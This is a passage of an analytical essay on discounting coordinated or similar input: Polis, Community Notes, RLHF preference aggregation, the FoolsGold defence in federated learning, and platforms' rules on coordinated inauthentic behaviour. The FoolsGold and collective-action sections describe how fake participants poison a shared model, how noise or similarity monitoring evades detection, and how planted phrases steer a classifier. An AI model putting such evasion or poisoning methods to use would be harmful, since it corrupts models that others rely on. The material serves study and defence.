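Polis is open-source software that organisers have used for public consultations, most famously in Taiwan. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software then sorts people into a few groups according to how similarly they have voted. To find statements with broad support, it calculates a score called group-informed consensus by taking the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares together.

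Suppose that a consultation has one group of 900 people and another of 100.

| Statement | Agreement among the 900 | Agreement among the 100 | Agreement overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cap all rents" | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| "Publish landlords' safety records" | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

The rent cap has 230 more supporters, but the safety records score twice as high. The scores would not change if each group had 500 members, or if the larger had 9 million. Size matters only for very small groups, because Polis adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each group's votes. This stops two people who happen to agree from counting as a unanimous group.

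Because the groups count equally, each member of the smaller group has more influence than each member of the larger one. If one more person in the smaller group supports publishing the safety records, that group's rate rises by one percentage point, while one more supporter in the larger group raises its rate by only a ninth of a point. A member of the smaller group therefore has nine times as much influence on this statement. On the rent cap, she has about 40 times as much, because her group also has the lower rate of agreement, and when the rates are multiplied, a rise in the lower rate increases the result more than an equal rise in the higher one.

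This gives a permanent minority some protection, since the 900 can no longer push a statement to the top by themselves. But it does this by giving the minority a near-veto, and the majority has one too. In Ingham and Kolodny's example, where all white voters support white supremacy and all black voters oppose it, the statements "keep white supremacy" and "abolish it" would both score almost zero. If two blocs always disagree, no statement can score well. That matters less in Polis than in a legislature, because organisers mostly use the scores to find statements worth discussing, and someone else makes the decision.

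### What each rule assumes about agreement

The tenants' union example shows how differently these rules can treat the same bloc. As before, the 300 members and 300 of the 700 unaffiliated users support A, and the other 400 support B. For the funding rules, suppose each user gives £1 to the option she prefers and Buterin's M is 1. For the bridging rules, suppose the software puts the members on one side and everyone else on the other.

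| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal count | 600 | 400 | A |
| Quadratic funding | 359,400 | 159,600 | A |
| Buterin's limit | 179,700 | 79,800 | A |
| Connection-oriented rule, with the union as one group | 100,092 | 159,600 | B |
| Community Notes' helpfulness score | 0.51 | 0.09 | A |
| Polis's group-informed consensus | 0.43 | 0.002 | A |

Buterin's limit halves both subsidies, so it doesn't change how a fixed pool is divided. Each pair of supporters has shared £1, whether they are fellow union members or strangers, so the rule treats them the same. It would discount the members more than the strangers only if the members had also given to other projects together, or had given more.

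B wins under the connection-oriented rule, which is based on the assumption that members support A partly for one another's sake. If each member instead gave £1 only because she expected to benefit herself, the rule takes money from a project that 600 people wanted. The discount is the same in either case because it is calculated from the list of members.

The bridging rules stop the union from gaining by its size, but they also give it as much say as the other 700 users put together. In the Community Notes model, each member carries 2.3 times the weight of an unaffiliated user. With Polis, the union's unanimous rejection of B is nearly enough to eliminate it. Even ten unanimous members would put A well ahead, at 0.39 to 0.05, if the software recognised them as a group. Tenants have a reason to hide their membership under a rule that gives each member less weight, but under these rules they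 would benefit from being recognised as a group.

Whether such a veto is reasonable depends on what the users were asked. If A and B are ways of helping people with their rent, a small group that would gain nothing from B has a real complaint, though it hardly outweighs 400 others. If the question is whether rents rose faster than wages, the union members may all agree because one official made a mistake, and requiring their consent would let that mistake block the correct answer. The notes on the Los Angeles election had much the same problem.

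For questions of fact, the bridging rules also assume that the division they find is the main reason people make the same errors. For practical reasons, Community Notes places each rater on a single scale. This can correct for party loyalty, but not for errors the two sides share. If conservatives and liberals have all read the same wrong figure for last year's rents, both sides will support a note that repeats it, and the model will score the note as helpful.

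## Discounting similar feedback when training a shared AI model

Developers who train an AI model on people's feedback also have to combine similar input. They can discount it at several points in training, and only some of those discounts take the form of weights.

### Where a discount can enter

Suppose the developers want the tenants' union's 300 members to have less influence on the model.

| Stage of training | What the developers could do | What they would need |
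|---|---|---|
| Choosing who gives feedback | Invite only 75 of the members | A way to recognise members |
| Removing duplicates | Keep one copy of matching comparisons | The comparisons alone |
| Weighting raters | Multiply each member's comparisons by one quarter | A record of who made each comparison |
| Fitting the reward model | Change the rule that turns comparisons into scores | Depends on the rule |
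| Combining updates from many devices | Shrink updates that point the same way | Each device's own update |

Inviting only 75 of the 300 members has the same effect on the totals as giving all 300 a weight of one quarter. Either way, A gets 375 and loses to B's 400. But the invitation limit excludes 225 people, and someone inspecting the training formula would not find that limit, because every comparison in the data has full weight.

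### FoolsGold

The clearest early example of a similarity discount comes from federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant uses its own data to calculate how the model's parameters should change, and the server averages these updates. Since the server never receives the data, it's hard to tell whether ten updates came from ten hospitals or from one person with ten accounts.

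Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that an attacker may need only two fake accounts to corrupt a shared model. They had ten honest participants, each holding the images of one digit, train a model to recognise handwritten digits. They then added fake participants that labelled 1s as 7s. One fake made the finished model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2 per cent. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so two fakes could outvote it on that digit.

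Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that fake participants with a common goal will produce more similar updates than honest participants with different data. It sets each participant's weight as follows:

1. Add up the participant's updates from all rounds so far, which averages out some of the random variation between rounds.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two participants' totals. Call participant i's highest similarity to anyone else vᵢ.
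3. If i resembles a participant j whose own highest similarity vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, multiply the similarity counted against i by vᵢ/vⱼ. This step is called pardoning.
4. Subtract i's highest remaining similarity from 1, and divide by the largest such result among all participants. Call the answer αᵢ.
5. Calculate ln(αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

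The server multiplies the participant's update by the result. (The full formula has one more setting, which the experiments leave at 1.)

The last step gives most participants either no weight or full weight. The weight is zero when α is below about 0.38 and full when α is above about 0.62. If most participants have a highest similarity of 0.2, anyone whose highest similarity is 0.5 or less counts fully, and anyone at 0.7 or more doesn't count.

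Pardoning protects an honest participant who happens to resemble the fakes. If her similarity to one of them is 0.6 and the fakes' similarity to each other is 0.95, she would get half weight without pardoning. Pardoning reduces the 0.6 to 0.38, which restores her full weight.

FoolsGold gives zero weight to two honest participants who mainly resemble each other if their similarity is 0.7. Two estimates whose errors correlate at 0.7 still carry as much information as 1.18 independent ones. Similar updates aren't quite the same as correlated errors, but the contrast is large. FoolsGold excludes a tight bloc, whereas the jury theorem would at most justify discounting it to a single vote. Exclusion makes sense for fake participants, since a single copy of a false label is still false. But if the bloc consists of two honest hospitals with similar patients, the model loses the information from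 both.

FoolsGold worked well in most of Fung and colleagues' tests. It held off 990 fake participants when there were only ten honest ones, and the model stayed accurate. It did worst against a lone attacker, who has no other attackers to resemble. In one such test, on records of network intrusions, it wrongly penalised an honest participant. Fung and colleagues also varied how much the honest participants' data overlapped, and the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time at every level. That is reassuring about attacks, but it doesn't show how much weight honest participants lost.

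Fung and colleagues also considered attackers who know the rule. Two fakes can add opposite random noise to their updates, so that the updates look different but the noise cancels when the server adds them up. To counter this, they compared only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions. Using fewer than a tenth of the parameters defeated the attack, but with only a hundredth, honest participants began to look like colluders too. Fakes can also monitor their own similarity and send harmful updates only when it is low. This can succeed if they set a strict enough similarity limit, but a stricter limit makes each fake send harmful updates less often, so the attacker needs more fakes. At a limit of 0.01, for example, the attacker needs at least ten fakes for every honest participant they oppose.

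### Honest hospitals that look alike

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on a task where honest participants do have a lot in common. They divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They measured how often the model gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived. Guessing would score 0.5. With FoolsGold and no attack, the model scored 0.889.

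FoolsGold still scored 0.892 when ten fake hospitals trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. Taking the median of the updates, a common alternative, scored 0.186 in the same test because the fakes made up half the participants. But when each fake submitted the same harmful update plus a large amount of its own random noise, the fakes' updates resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' updates did. The honest hospitals' data all reflected the same medicine, so their updates were more alike, and FoolsGold reduced their weights instead. Five fakes started with a third of the total weight, had all of it 16 rounds later, and lowered the score to 0.464.

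This test was somewhat harsh on FoolsGold, because Tertulino and colleagues left out its focus on important parameters, which Fung and colleagues had added partly to deal with noise. FoolsGold also withstood smaller amounts of noise. Still, the honest hospitals lost their weight because they had all observed the same thing, which is also why the fifty nurses would lose theirs under a rule that penalises agreement.

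*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) likewise warns that honest participants with similar histories can cause false positives, and also that FoolsGold scales badly because it compares every pair of participants. A thousand participants require about 500,000 comparisons, and a million require about 500 billion.

Other defences filter out unusual updates instead of similar ones. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research showing that these filters can exclude honest participants with rare data, who often belong to minority groups. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with such a filter, which can catch the lone attacker that FoolsGold misses. With both in place, an honest hospital could lose its influence because its patients are too similar to another hospital's or too different from everyone else's.

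Tertulino and colleagues propose checking identities instead. A licensing authority gives each real hospital a credential, and the system rejects updates from anyone without one. This removes the extra accounts without penalising hospitals for agreeing. With the check in place, the model scored 0.873 under attack and 0.874 without an attack. This result follows almost directly from assuming that the authority is honest and keeps its signing key safe. The check does not protect against real hospitals that misbehave. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the average score fell to 0.411, and adding the median to the identity check brought it back to 0.893.

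### How RLHF treats a minority bloc

RLHF can leave a bloc without influence even if no one discounts its members' feedback. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers that are almost tied, with slightly over half of raters preferring one of them. If developers push the model as hard as possible towards high scores, it will always give the slightly more popular answer. Nearly half of the raters then have no effect on what the model does, even though all raters were weighted equally. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of RLHF's undesirable properties, including giving minority groups too little weight.

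A minority can do better when there are more than two answers. Suppose a third answer, C, explains both how to contest a rent increase and how to budget for it. Of 1,000 users, 600 rank the answers A, C, B and 400 rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each rival | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 0% over C | 20% | 0% |
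| C | 40% over A, 100% over B | 70% | 40% |

Under idealised conditions, the reward model ranks answers by the average, so C comes first. It is the first choice of only 400 people, but the other 600 don't mind it. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of averaging favours compromises over answers that a narrower majority supports. However, many prominent developers reduce comparisons to majority verdicts before training, which gives a different result. Answers then rank by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method known as Copeland's rule. A wins both of its contests by 600 to 400, so it ranks above C, the compromise. The survey is second-hand evidence about developers' practice, but it suggests that many of them discard information that would have helped the minority.

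The figures in the table could also show a flaw, if B is only a clumsier version of C. With A and C as the only answers, A would win by 600 to 400. Adding B puts C ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of copies in the training data may depend on little more than how developers sampled them. Merging near-identical answers would fix this without reducing any rater's weight, and answers, unlike people, have no claim to equal treatment. But a copy can be hard to tell from a compromise, because both can produce exactly the same comparisons.

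### Proportional preference learning

Kim and colleagues propose a method that gives groups influence in proportion to their size. For each answer i, they find u(i), its lowest share of support against any single rival, which is the last column of the table. The model then gives the answer with probability

u(i) / (sum of u over all answers).

In the example, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, C 40 per cent and B never. These are the shares of users who rank each answer first. The method works because people who rank an answer first prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't be larger than u(i). The developers don't need a membership list or even a record of who made which comparison.

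The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Suppose the 600 users who like A best pretend to rank C last, behind B. Under the averaging rule, C's average falls from 70 to 40 per cent and A wins, so the lie works. Under the proportional method, the lie raises B's lowest share from 0 to 40 per cent and leaves A's and C's unchanged. A's probability then falls from 60 to 43 per cent, which leaves the 600 worse off.

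A group can't increase u for its favourite, because its members already prefer that answer in every comparison. It can only reduce u for the rivals, and it can't push any rival below the share of other people who honestly rank that rival first. If the group's share of the population is w, its favourite's probability therefore can't exceed

u / (u + 1 − w),

where u belongs to the favourite. Take a group of 30 per cent. If its favourite has a u of 0.3, the limit is 30 per cent, so lying can't give the group more than its share. If u is 0.5, because many other people also like the answer better than its rivals, the limit is about 42 per cent. Kim and colleagues show that the limit is never above (1 + w)/2, or 65 per cent for this group.

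They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group that misreported its preferences gained 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and less than 0.1 under one version of the proportional method. Serving minorities made the recommendations less popular overall. Recommendations from the most proportional version beat a randomly chosen film in 60 per cent of comparisons, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF.

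The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with 3 billion parameters and measured how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

| Test | Proportional method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people | 9% | 0% |
| Style of answers to general prompts | 50% | 38% |
| Level of expertise in answers to general prompts | 14% | 13% |

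There is hardly any difference in the last row, and in the first row the worst-served group still got less than a tenth of its share. Part of the problem is that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information. Two populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that with ten possible answers, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee every group more than 20 per cent of its share.

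Another approach, from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), trains several reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of models that score the first higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. With five reward models and the 600 to 400 split, three would score A higher. Developers train a separate language model on each and can then pick one at random for each request, show users several answers or let users choose. The paper proves that developers can drop reward models whose rankings differ sharply from most people's without losing much overall accuracy. Dropping them might remove dangerous views, but it could also remove the views of a small group with unusual interests.

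Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler rule called random dictatorship, under which a lottery picks one participant and the model follows her preferences. Nobody can gain by misreporting, because a participant's report matters only if she wins, and a lie would then make the model follow preferences she doesn't hold. If all 300 union members want the same thing, they get it 30 per cent of the time. Like proportionality in general, these approaches suit questions about interests better than questions of fact.

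### Users who organise to change a model

Developers have good reason to guard against people who submit false feedback to damage a model, but people with an ordinary grievance can also organise to influence one. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) defines it as users coordinating changes to shared data to steer a system. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) traces the idea to Olson's work on groups and to a 2023 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that applied it to machine learning.

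In the basic model, a fraction α of the people who supply training data change theirs according to an agreed plan, and the platform trains on the mixture. They might plant a signal, which means teaching the model to connect an unusual feature with a chosen result. Suppose a city's housing department trains a model to sort repair requests, using 100,000 past requests that tenants marked as urgent or not urgent. Members of the tenants' union all add the same rare phrase to their requests and mark them urgent. Fifty other tenants happen to use the phrase in requests that aren't urgent.

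| Members taking part | Members who mark "urgent" | Members who forget | Share of requests with the phrase marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.25%), no mistakes | 250 | 0 | 83% |
| 250 (0.25%), 10% make mistakes | 225 | 25 | 75% |
| 500 (0.5%), 40% make mistakes | 300 | 200 | 55% |

A model that fits these data well will treat the phrase as a sign of urgency in all three cases, but the evidence is strongest when members are careful. *Sync or Sink* (2025) similarly reports that a collective of 0.25 per cent with 10 per cent noise outperformed one twice as large with 40 per cent noise.

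The number of people a collective needs depends on how rare its signal is. In the housing example, 51 careful members would outnumber the 50 outsiders who use the phrase, while supplying only about 0.05 per cent of the requests. The union needs the weight of more than 100 people out of 1,000 to make A beat B, because 700 other users have already expressed a view on that question. A small bloc can have a large effect where nobody else has submitted anything.

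*Statistical Collusion* finds that a collective's absolute size matters as well as its share of users. One likely reason is that members have to use their own data to work out how the platform will react. One per cent of a platform with 1,000 users is ten people, who can learn very little this way, whereas 1 per cent of a million is 10,000.

Collectives can also interfere with each other. In experiments on classifying text and recommending items, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a group that succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time by itself dropped to nearly 25 per cent when a second group was active. Groups can also help each other by accident. One union's success therefore doesn't establish how much influence unions would have if several tried. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro,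 Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provides bounds on a collective's influence that the collective can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

A rule like FoolsGold would probably treat the 250 tenants as fakes. If they trained the housing model on their own phones, their updates would all push it to connect the phrase with urgency, and FoolsGold is designed to detect updates with a shared goal. An identity check would distinguish the tenants from one person with 250 accounts, but it couldn't establish whether their repairs were really urgent. The department could find that out by inspecting a random sample of the homes. If the repairs were urgent, the tenants told the truth and added a phrase; otherwise their reports were false, and the department has a reason to discount them regardless of their similarity.

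### AI raters

Some of the feedback that trains models now comes from other models. In their tests of style and expertise, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to supply a comparison for each of some 52,000 prompts, and then to classify the trained model's answers. If GPT-4.1 consistently misidentifies expert answers, the error would affect both the training and the test, and the results wouldn't reveal it.

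Using several AI raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Models that learned from much of the same text may well share errors. Developers can measure how often they do, as they can with people, by using questions with known answers. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and are both wrong on 12 per cent of questions, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, five models provide as much information as 1.7 independent raters, and a hundred provide as much as 2. Adding a sixth model to the five would add only about 0.05 of an independent rater. Adding an equally accurate person whose errors are independent of the models' would add one full independent rater, if the developers weighted her ratings properly.

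Default training does not discount similar feedback. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers A and B and prefer A by 600 to 400, and the developers then ask an AI rater the same question 10,000 times. If it always chooses B, B wins by 10,400 to 600. On a factual question, the AI's 10,000 judgments should together count as much as one judgment from a rater with the same accuracy. If the question is which answer would help the users more, they should not count as preferences.

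The argument from equality protects the tenants' union from a discount on questions about people's interests, but it gives AI raters little protection. It assumes that each person has a stake that doesn't shrink when other people share it. A model that rates answers about rent doesn't pay rent, so it loses nothing when its ratings get less weight. Even if AI systems could have interests of some kind, we would need a reason to think they have one in this question. Without such a stake, their ratings matter only for the information they add, so the case for a discount depends on measuring the raters' accuracy and shared errors.

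Developers may also ask a model to predict what 300 tenants would choose. The tenants have interests at stake, though the model doesn't, and all 300 predictions may contain the same mistake. The model is like a union official who works out what would suit her members. Its predictions deserve a lot of weight because many people will be affected, but they are only one model's estimate of what those people want. Asking the tenants would avoid the shared mistake.

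## Who decides what counts as inauthentic coordination

Developers who discount the tenants' union will meet less resistance if they call its feedback inauthentic, because few people defend fake feedback. This gives power to whoever defines the term. Facebook, now Meta, coined the best-known version, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", and has rewritten its definition several times.

### How Facebook's definition changed

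Facebook introduced the term in July 2018 while acting against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used social media to influence the 2016 US election. Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained it in a video that December. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, summarise his definition as pages or people working together to deceive others about who they are or what they are doing. Read literally, this includes people who use their real names but hide their purpose.

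Fake accounts later became the main test. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, announced that when fake accounts were "central to the operation" of a domestic campaign, Facebook would remove everyone directly involved, including people with authentic accounts. Deception that didn't depend on fake accounts was a lesser category, and staff could respond by issuing warnings, showing posts to fewer people (which works like a discount) or removing them (which is exclusion). Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined coordinated inauthentic behavior as "coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts central.

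Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, concerns networks of inauthentic accounts or pages controlled by the same person or people. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the "particularly sophisticated" kind, in which false identities are central and the operators use "adversarial methods" to evade detection or appear authentic. The policy forbids using such accounts to deceive people about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever the accounts represent. Earlier versions also prohibited deception about purpose and popularity, as the advertiser policy of the same name still does. Popularity matters most to an aggregator because false popularity distorts a count.

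The focus on fake accounts protects ordinary organisers, but it misses real people who do harm together. According to a leaked internal document reported in CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), this focus led Facebook to not act against real people who were plotting an insurrection before the attack on Congress in January 2021. Later that year, Facebook extended its approach to real accounts that break its other rules together, as Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms*. Such groups can be dangerous without being inauthentic, because a threat of violence is still a threat however many people make it.

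Other companies used different criteria. As of 2021, according to François and douek, Twitter's public archive of information operations included only those it could reliably attribute to a state, and Google had never published a precise definition. X later began checking Community Notes raters for anomalous correlations, which strangers can produce without deceiving anyone. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess the risk that people will manipulate their services through inauthentic use. Its preamble gives fake accounts and bots as examples, but the act doesn't define "inauthentic", so platforms still have to do much of the defining themselves.

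### Two disputed campaigns

In June 2020, TikTok users reserved seats at Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa without intending to go. The legal scholar evelyn douek describes the campaign, which grew out of a video by a grandmother from Iowa, in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media* (2020). Participants deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and told one another how to get a spare phone number and sign up with false details. Coda Story reported that the chairman of Trump's campaign claimed more than a million ticket requests, but that it wasn't clear how many were fake.

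Facebook tolerated the prank because it involved no fake accounts and didn't mislead Facebook's own users. That reason fits the later definition better than the 2018 one. Most of the activity also happened on other platforms. douek enjoyed the prank, but she asks whether people would have laughed if conspiracy theorists had done the same to a Biden rally. She argues that a ban can't exempt good causes, because people will never agree on which causes are good.

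The other case began that September, when the Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative group, was paying teenagers to post political messages. The teenagers posted prewritten comments from their own accounts, according to The Week's *Facebook and Twitter suspend teen accounts tied to Turning Point's domestic right-wing "troll farm"*. Indiana University's *Evidence of a coordinated network amplifying inauthentic narratives in the 2020 US election*, by researchers who had analysed the posts for the newspaper, describes identical messages, some with false claims about Covid-19 and electoral fraud. Twitter suspended 20 accounts for "platform manipulation and spam". Facebook also removed some accounts and opened an investigation.

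*Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (Gleicher, October 2020) linked a network of accounts to Rally Forge, a marketing firm. Facebook banned the firm and removed 202 Facebook accounts, 54 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. Many of the accounts used stock photographs and posed as right-leaning people from across the US, and in 2018 some had posed as left-leaning. Facebook's software had caught most of the fakes, which probably explains why the operators switched to "thinly veiled personas" with names slightly different from their own. Gleicher said the removals were based on the use of fictitious accounts to mislead people, and didn't cite payment or scripts.

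Turning Point Action called the work "sincere political activism conducted by real people", according to Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook bans marketing firm running troll farm for pro Trump youth group* (2020). This defence was partly right. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown Linked to U.S. Political Consultancy Rally Forge* found that the vast majority of the content was fairly standard advocacy, but it also found paid comments, many from people who didn't exist. Unlike the early press reports, it concluded that the teenagers appeared to be using fake accounts. If the teenagers used only their own accounts, Facebook's test would not have covered their activity on its own.

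Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, thought the platforms had no consistent rule. CJR quotes her as saying that enlisting supporters in coordinated efforts on social media is "a routine campaign practice". McGregor (2020), in *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms*, adds that platforms respond differently each time supporters push a hashtag or a cause, and sometimes don't respond at all. douek makes the more basic objection that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree". She asks how many accounts make a network, and whether a false location or an undisclosed payment makes an account fake.

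A rule can still set a cutoff for something that varies by degree, as a speed limit does, if everyone knows the cutoff beforehand. Some of Douek's questions also have firmer answers than others. An account usually either belongs to an additional person or doesn't, even if it's hard to find out which, whereas a person's opinion can be more or less spontaneous.

### Six possible tests

The two cases help compare the features people have in mind when they call a campaign inauthentic. The last column shows how each test would affect an open appeal from a union, church or party to its real members.

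| Test | Tulsa reservations | Teenagers paid to post from their own accounts | Rally Forge's invented voters | Open appeal to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Some fail | Pass | Fail | Passes, unless members hide their names for safety |
| False numbers | Fail | Pass, if each counts once | Fail | Passes |
| Hidden sponsor | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fails if members must each name who asked them |
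| Payment | Pass | Fail | Fail | Passes, except for paid staff |
| Scripted text | Pass | Fail | Probably fail | Often fails |
| Lack of conviction | Fail | Disputed | Fail | Some members fail |

A ban on false identities wouldn't affect most organised groups, but it needs an exception for people like the Arab Spring protesters who used invented names to avoid surveillance. An aggregator doesn't need a person's real name if it can confirm that she has only one account. A thinly disguised persona is a problem mainly if its owner also posts under her own name, because her input is then counted twice.

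Whether input gives a false count of people is closer to what an aggregator should care about. This test covers the Tulsa reservations, which Facebook's fake-account test missed, because someone planning the rally would have counted people who weren't coming. The remedy it suggests is to count each real person once. The union's 300 inputs pass if they come from 300 members, even if the inputs are very similar. The test is less clear for the paid teenagers. They were real people, but a reader who saw fifty of their comments might have taken them for fifty unprompted opinions.

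The hidden sponsor misled that reader. Douek describes a similar case, in which 14 purportedly independent Facebook pages published the same articles from the conservative site The Daily Wire at the same time with the same text. Facebook ruled that this wasn't coordinated inauthentic behaviour because the accounts weren't fake, although it later admitted that the pages had broken its rules on paid content. Making sponsors identify themselves would deal with both cases. But if every participant had to name whoever prompted them, a churchgoer would have to mention the sermon, and NAACP members in 1950s Alabama would have had to reveal their membership. The organiser should therefore be the one required to disclose, since it can say who is paying and how many people it contacted without naming those people.

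Payment alone is weak evidence that coordination is inauthentic. Unions and parties have paid staff, and developers pay the annotators whose comparisons train their models. When employees of Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign tweeted identical messages, platforms were unsure what to do. Payment matters when it depends on the answer. An annotator who earns the same for choosing A or B has no financial reason to misreport her view, but a teenager paid to post a particular sentence has one.

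A test based on scripts would hurt ordinary organisers most. In 2020, Shahid Buttar, a left-wing candidate challenging Nancy Pelosi for her seat in Congress, asked supporters to start posting #PelosiMustGo at noon. According to The Atlantic's *It's Not Misinformation. It's Amplified Propaganda*, he told them to use no more than two hashtags, or Twitter would mark them as spam. He gave these instructions openly to real supporters, but the result was the synchrony that detectors look for, and the hashtag limit was designed to avoid a filter. Charities' form letters would fail the test too. A script is good evidence that the senders added few arguments of their own, but it doesn't show that any of them lied.

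Conviction is the hardest to observe. Turning Point Action said its posters passionately believed what they wrote, but nobody could check that from the posts. Rally Forge's accounts were more revealing, because some changed sides between 2018 and 2020. Real members of ordinary groups also submit input they don't fully believe. A legislator may vote the party line against her own view, and the 120 union members who supported A under a pact would have gained more from B.

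False identities and false numbers are therefore the best grounds for calling input inauthentic, and the union's open appeal involves neither. If a sponsor is hidden, the aggregator should seek disclosure before applying a discount. Scripted or paid input may still deserve less weight on a question of fact, where the script or payment makes it weaker evidence, but the aggregator should give that as its reason and not accuse the senders of deception.

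### Who should apply the test

Platform operators and AI developers have evidence that nobody else has, such as login records. Facebook traced the network to Rally Forge even though the people behind it had tried to conceal their identities. But François and douek point out that a company can label a network coordinated inauthentic behaviour to look vigilant, or label it spam to disclose much less. The New York Times reported that Facebook was reluctant to act on the Daily Wire pages because it feared looking biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputed.

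For an AI developer, the conflict is sharpest when organised feedback criticises the developer. Suppose the company whose model the 1,000 users are rating also sells software that landlords use to set rents. The users compare an answer about rents that mentions this software (A) with one that leaves it out (B). They divide as before, with 600 for A, including the union's 300 members, and 400 for B. If the company decides that the union's feedback is inauthentic and gives each member a quarter of a vote, B wins by 400 to 375, and the company trains its model to leave out its own business. The staff could do this in good faith, because they look harder for coordination when the feedback is hostile. If the feedback and the vote weights are private, outsiders could not detect the bias.

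A regulator or court doesn't have this commercial interest, and it can demand evidence from everyone involved. New York's Attorney General found out who had filed millions of fake net neutrality comments, which the FCC couldn't have done by comparing texts. But governments also take part in these disputes. François and douek describe how Facebook exposed a network run by people associated with the French military, targeting audiences in Mali and the Central African Republic. Politico then revealed that the French government had been sending Facebook evidence of a Russian campaign in Africa. The evidence may have been sound, but France was asking Facebook to act against a rival while people linked to its own military were breaking the same rule. Such tips are informal, so they don't appear in the platforms' counts of government requests.

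An independent board has no product to protect or election to win. In May 2021, CJR reported that the Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its decisions, had told Facebook to restore a comment in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The board judged the restriction unnecessary and disproportionate. The case shows that a board can overrule the company, although it concerned bullying, not coordination. A board would need the operator's records to decide whether one person controls fifty accounts, and it would probably see only cases that someone appealed.

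Participants could also choose the rule themselves. They have to live with the results, which gives their choice a kind of legitimacy that an outside expert's lacks. But the 700 users outside the union could vote to give its members a quarter of a vote each. Someone must also decide how much the members count in that vote, which is the same question the vote is meant to settle. Counting them fully still leaves them outnumbered, and requiring their separate consent lets them veto any discount on themselves. Participants would do better to agree on a rule before anyone knows which groups it will affect, but in a system that is already running, most people can guess which groups those are.

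That leaves a fixed public formula, which nobody can change in a particular case to favour a friend. Outsiders can also test it. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) analyses a year of Community Notes, which was possible because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta and TikTok publish neither for their own versions.

The formula's designers still make choices that decide results. The connection-oriented funding rule, for example, treats each listed group roughly as one donor. With the tenants' union listed as a single group, B beat A by 159,600 to 100,092. If the organisers listed the same members by building, as 50 groups of six, A would win by 177,885 to 159,600, even though no donation had changed. The choice of threshold can also decide a result. In the simplified Community Notes example, the note that 70 per cent of each side found helpful scored 0.5,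 which clears X's threshold of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.55, the note would stay hidden. Publishing the formula lets people see these choices, but someone still has to justify them.

Different bodies can share this work, with an operator collecting the evidence, participants or a legislature choosing the test, and a board hearing appeals. When feedback concerns the developer's own conduct, the case for having someone else decide is especially strong, even if that makes the decision slower.

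### Safeguards and how they have worked

douek argues that platforms must be seen to define the offence before they punish it. Their usual reply is that detailed rules help manipulators, and she accepts that there is a trade-off. An aggregator can reduce it by publishing the test, such as one person one account, while keeping secret the signals it uses to detect violations. It can also publish worked cases. A union's officials could then check beforehand whether an email to members would cost them weight.

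Facebook's record suggests that a published definition isn't enough. The company's head of security explained the Tulsa ruling on Twitter, after the event and partly in answer to douek's question. In the October *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) promised to explain the "gray areas" with examples of recent enforcement. The report was meant to be the first in a series, but François and douek found a year later that no others had followed.

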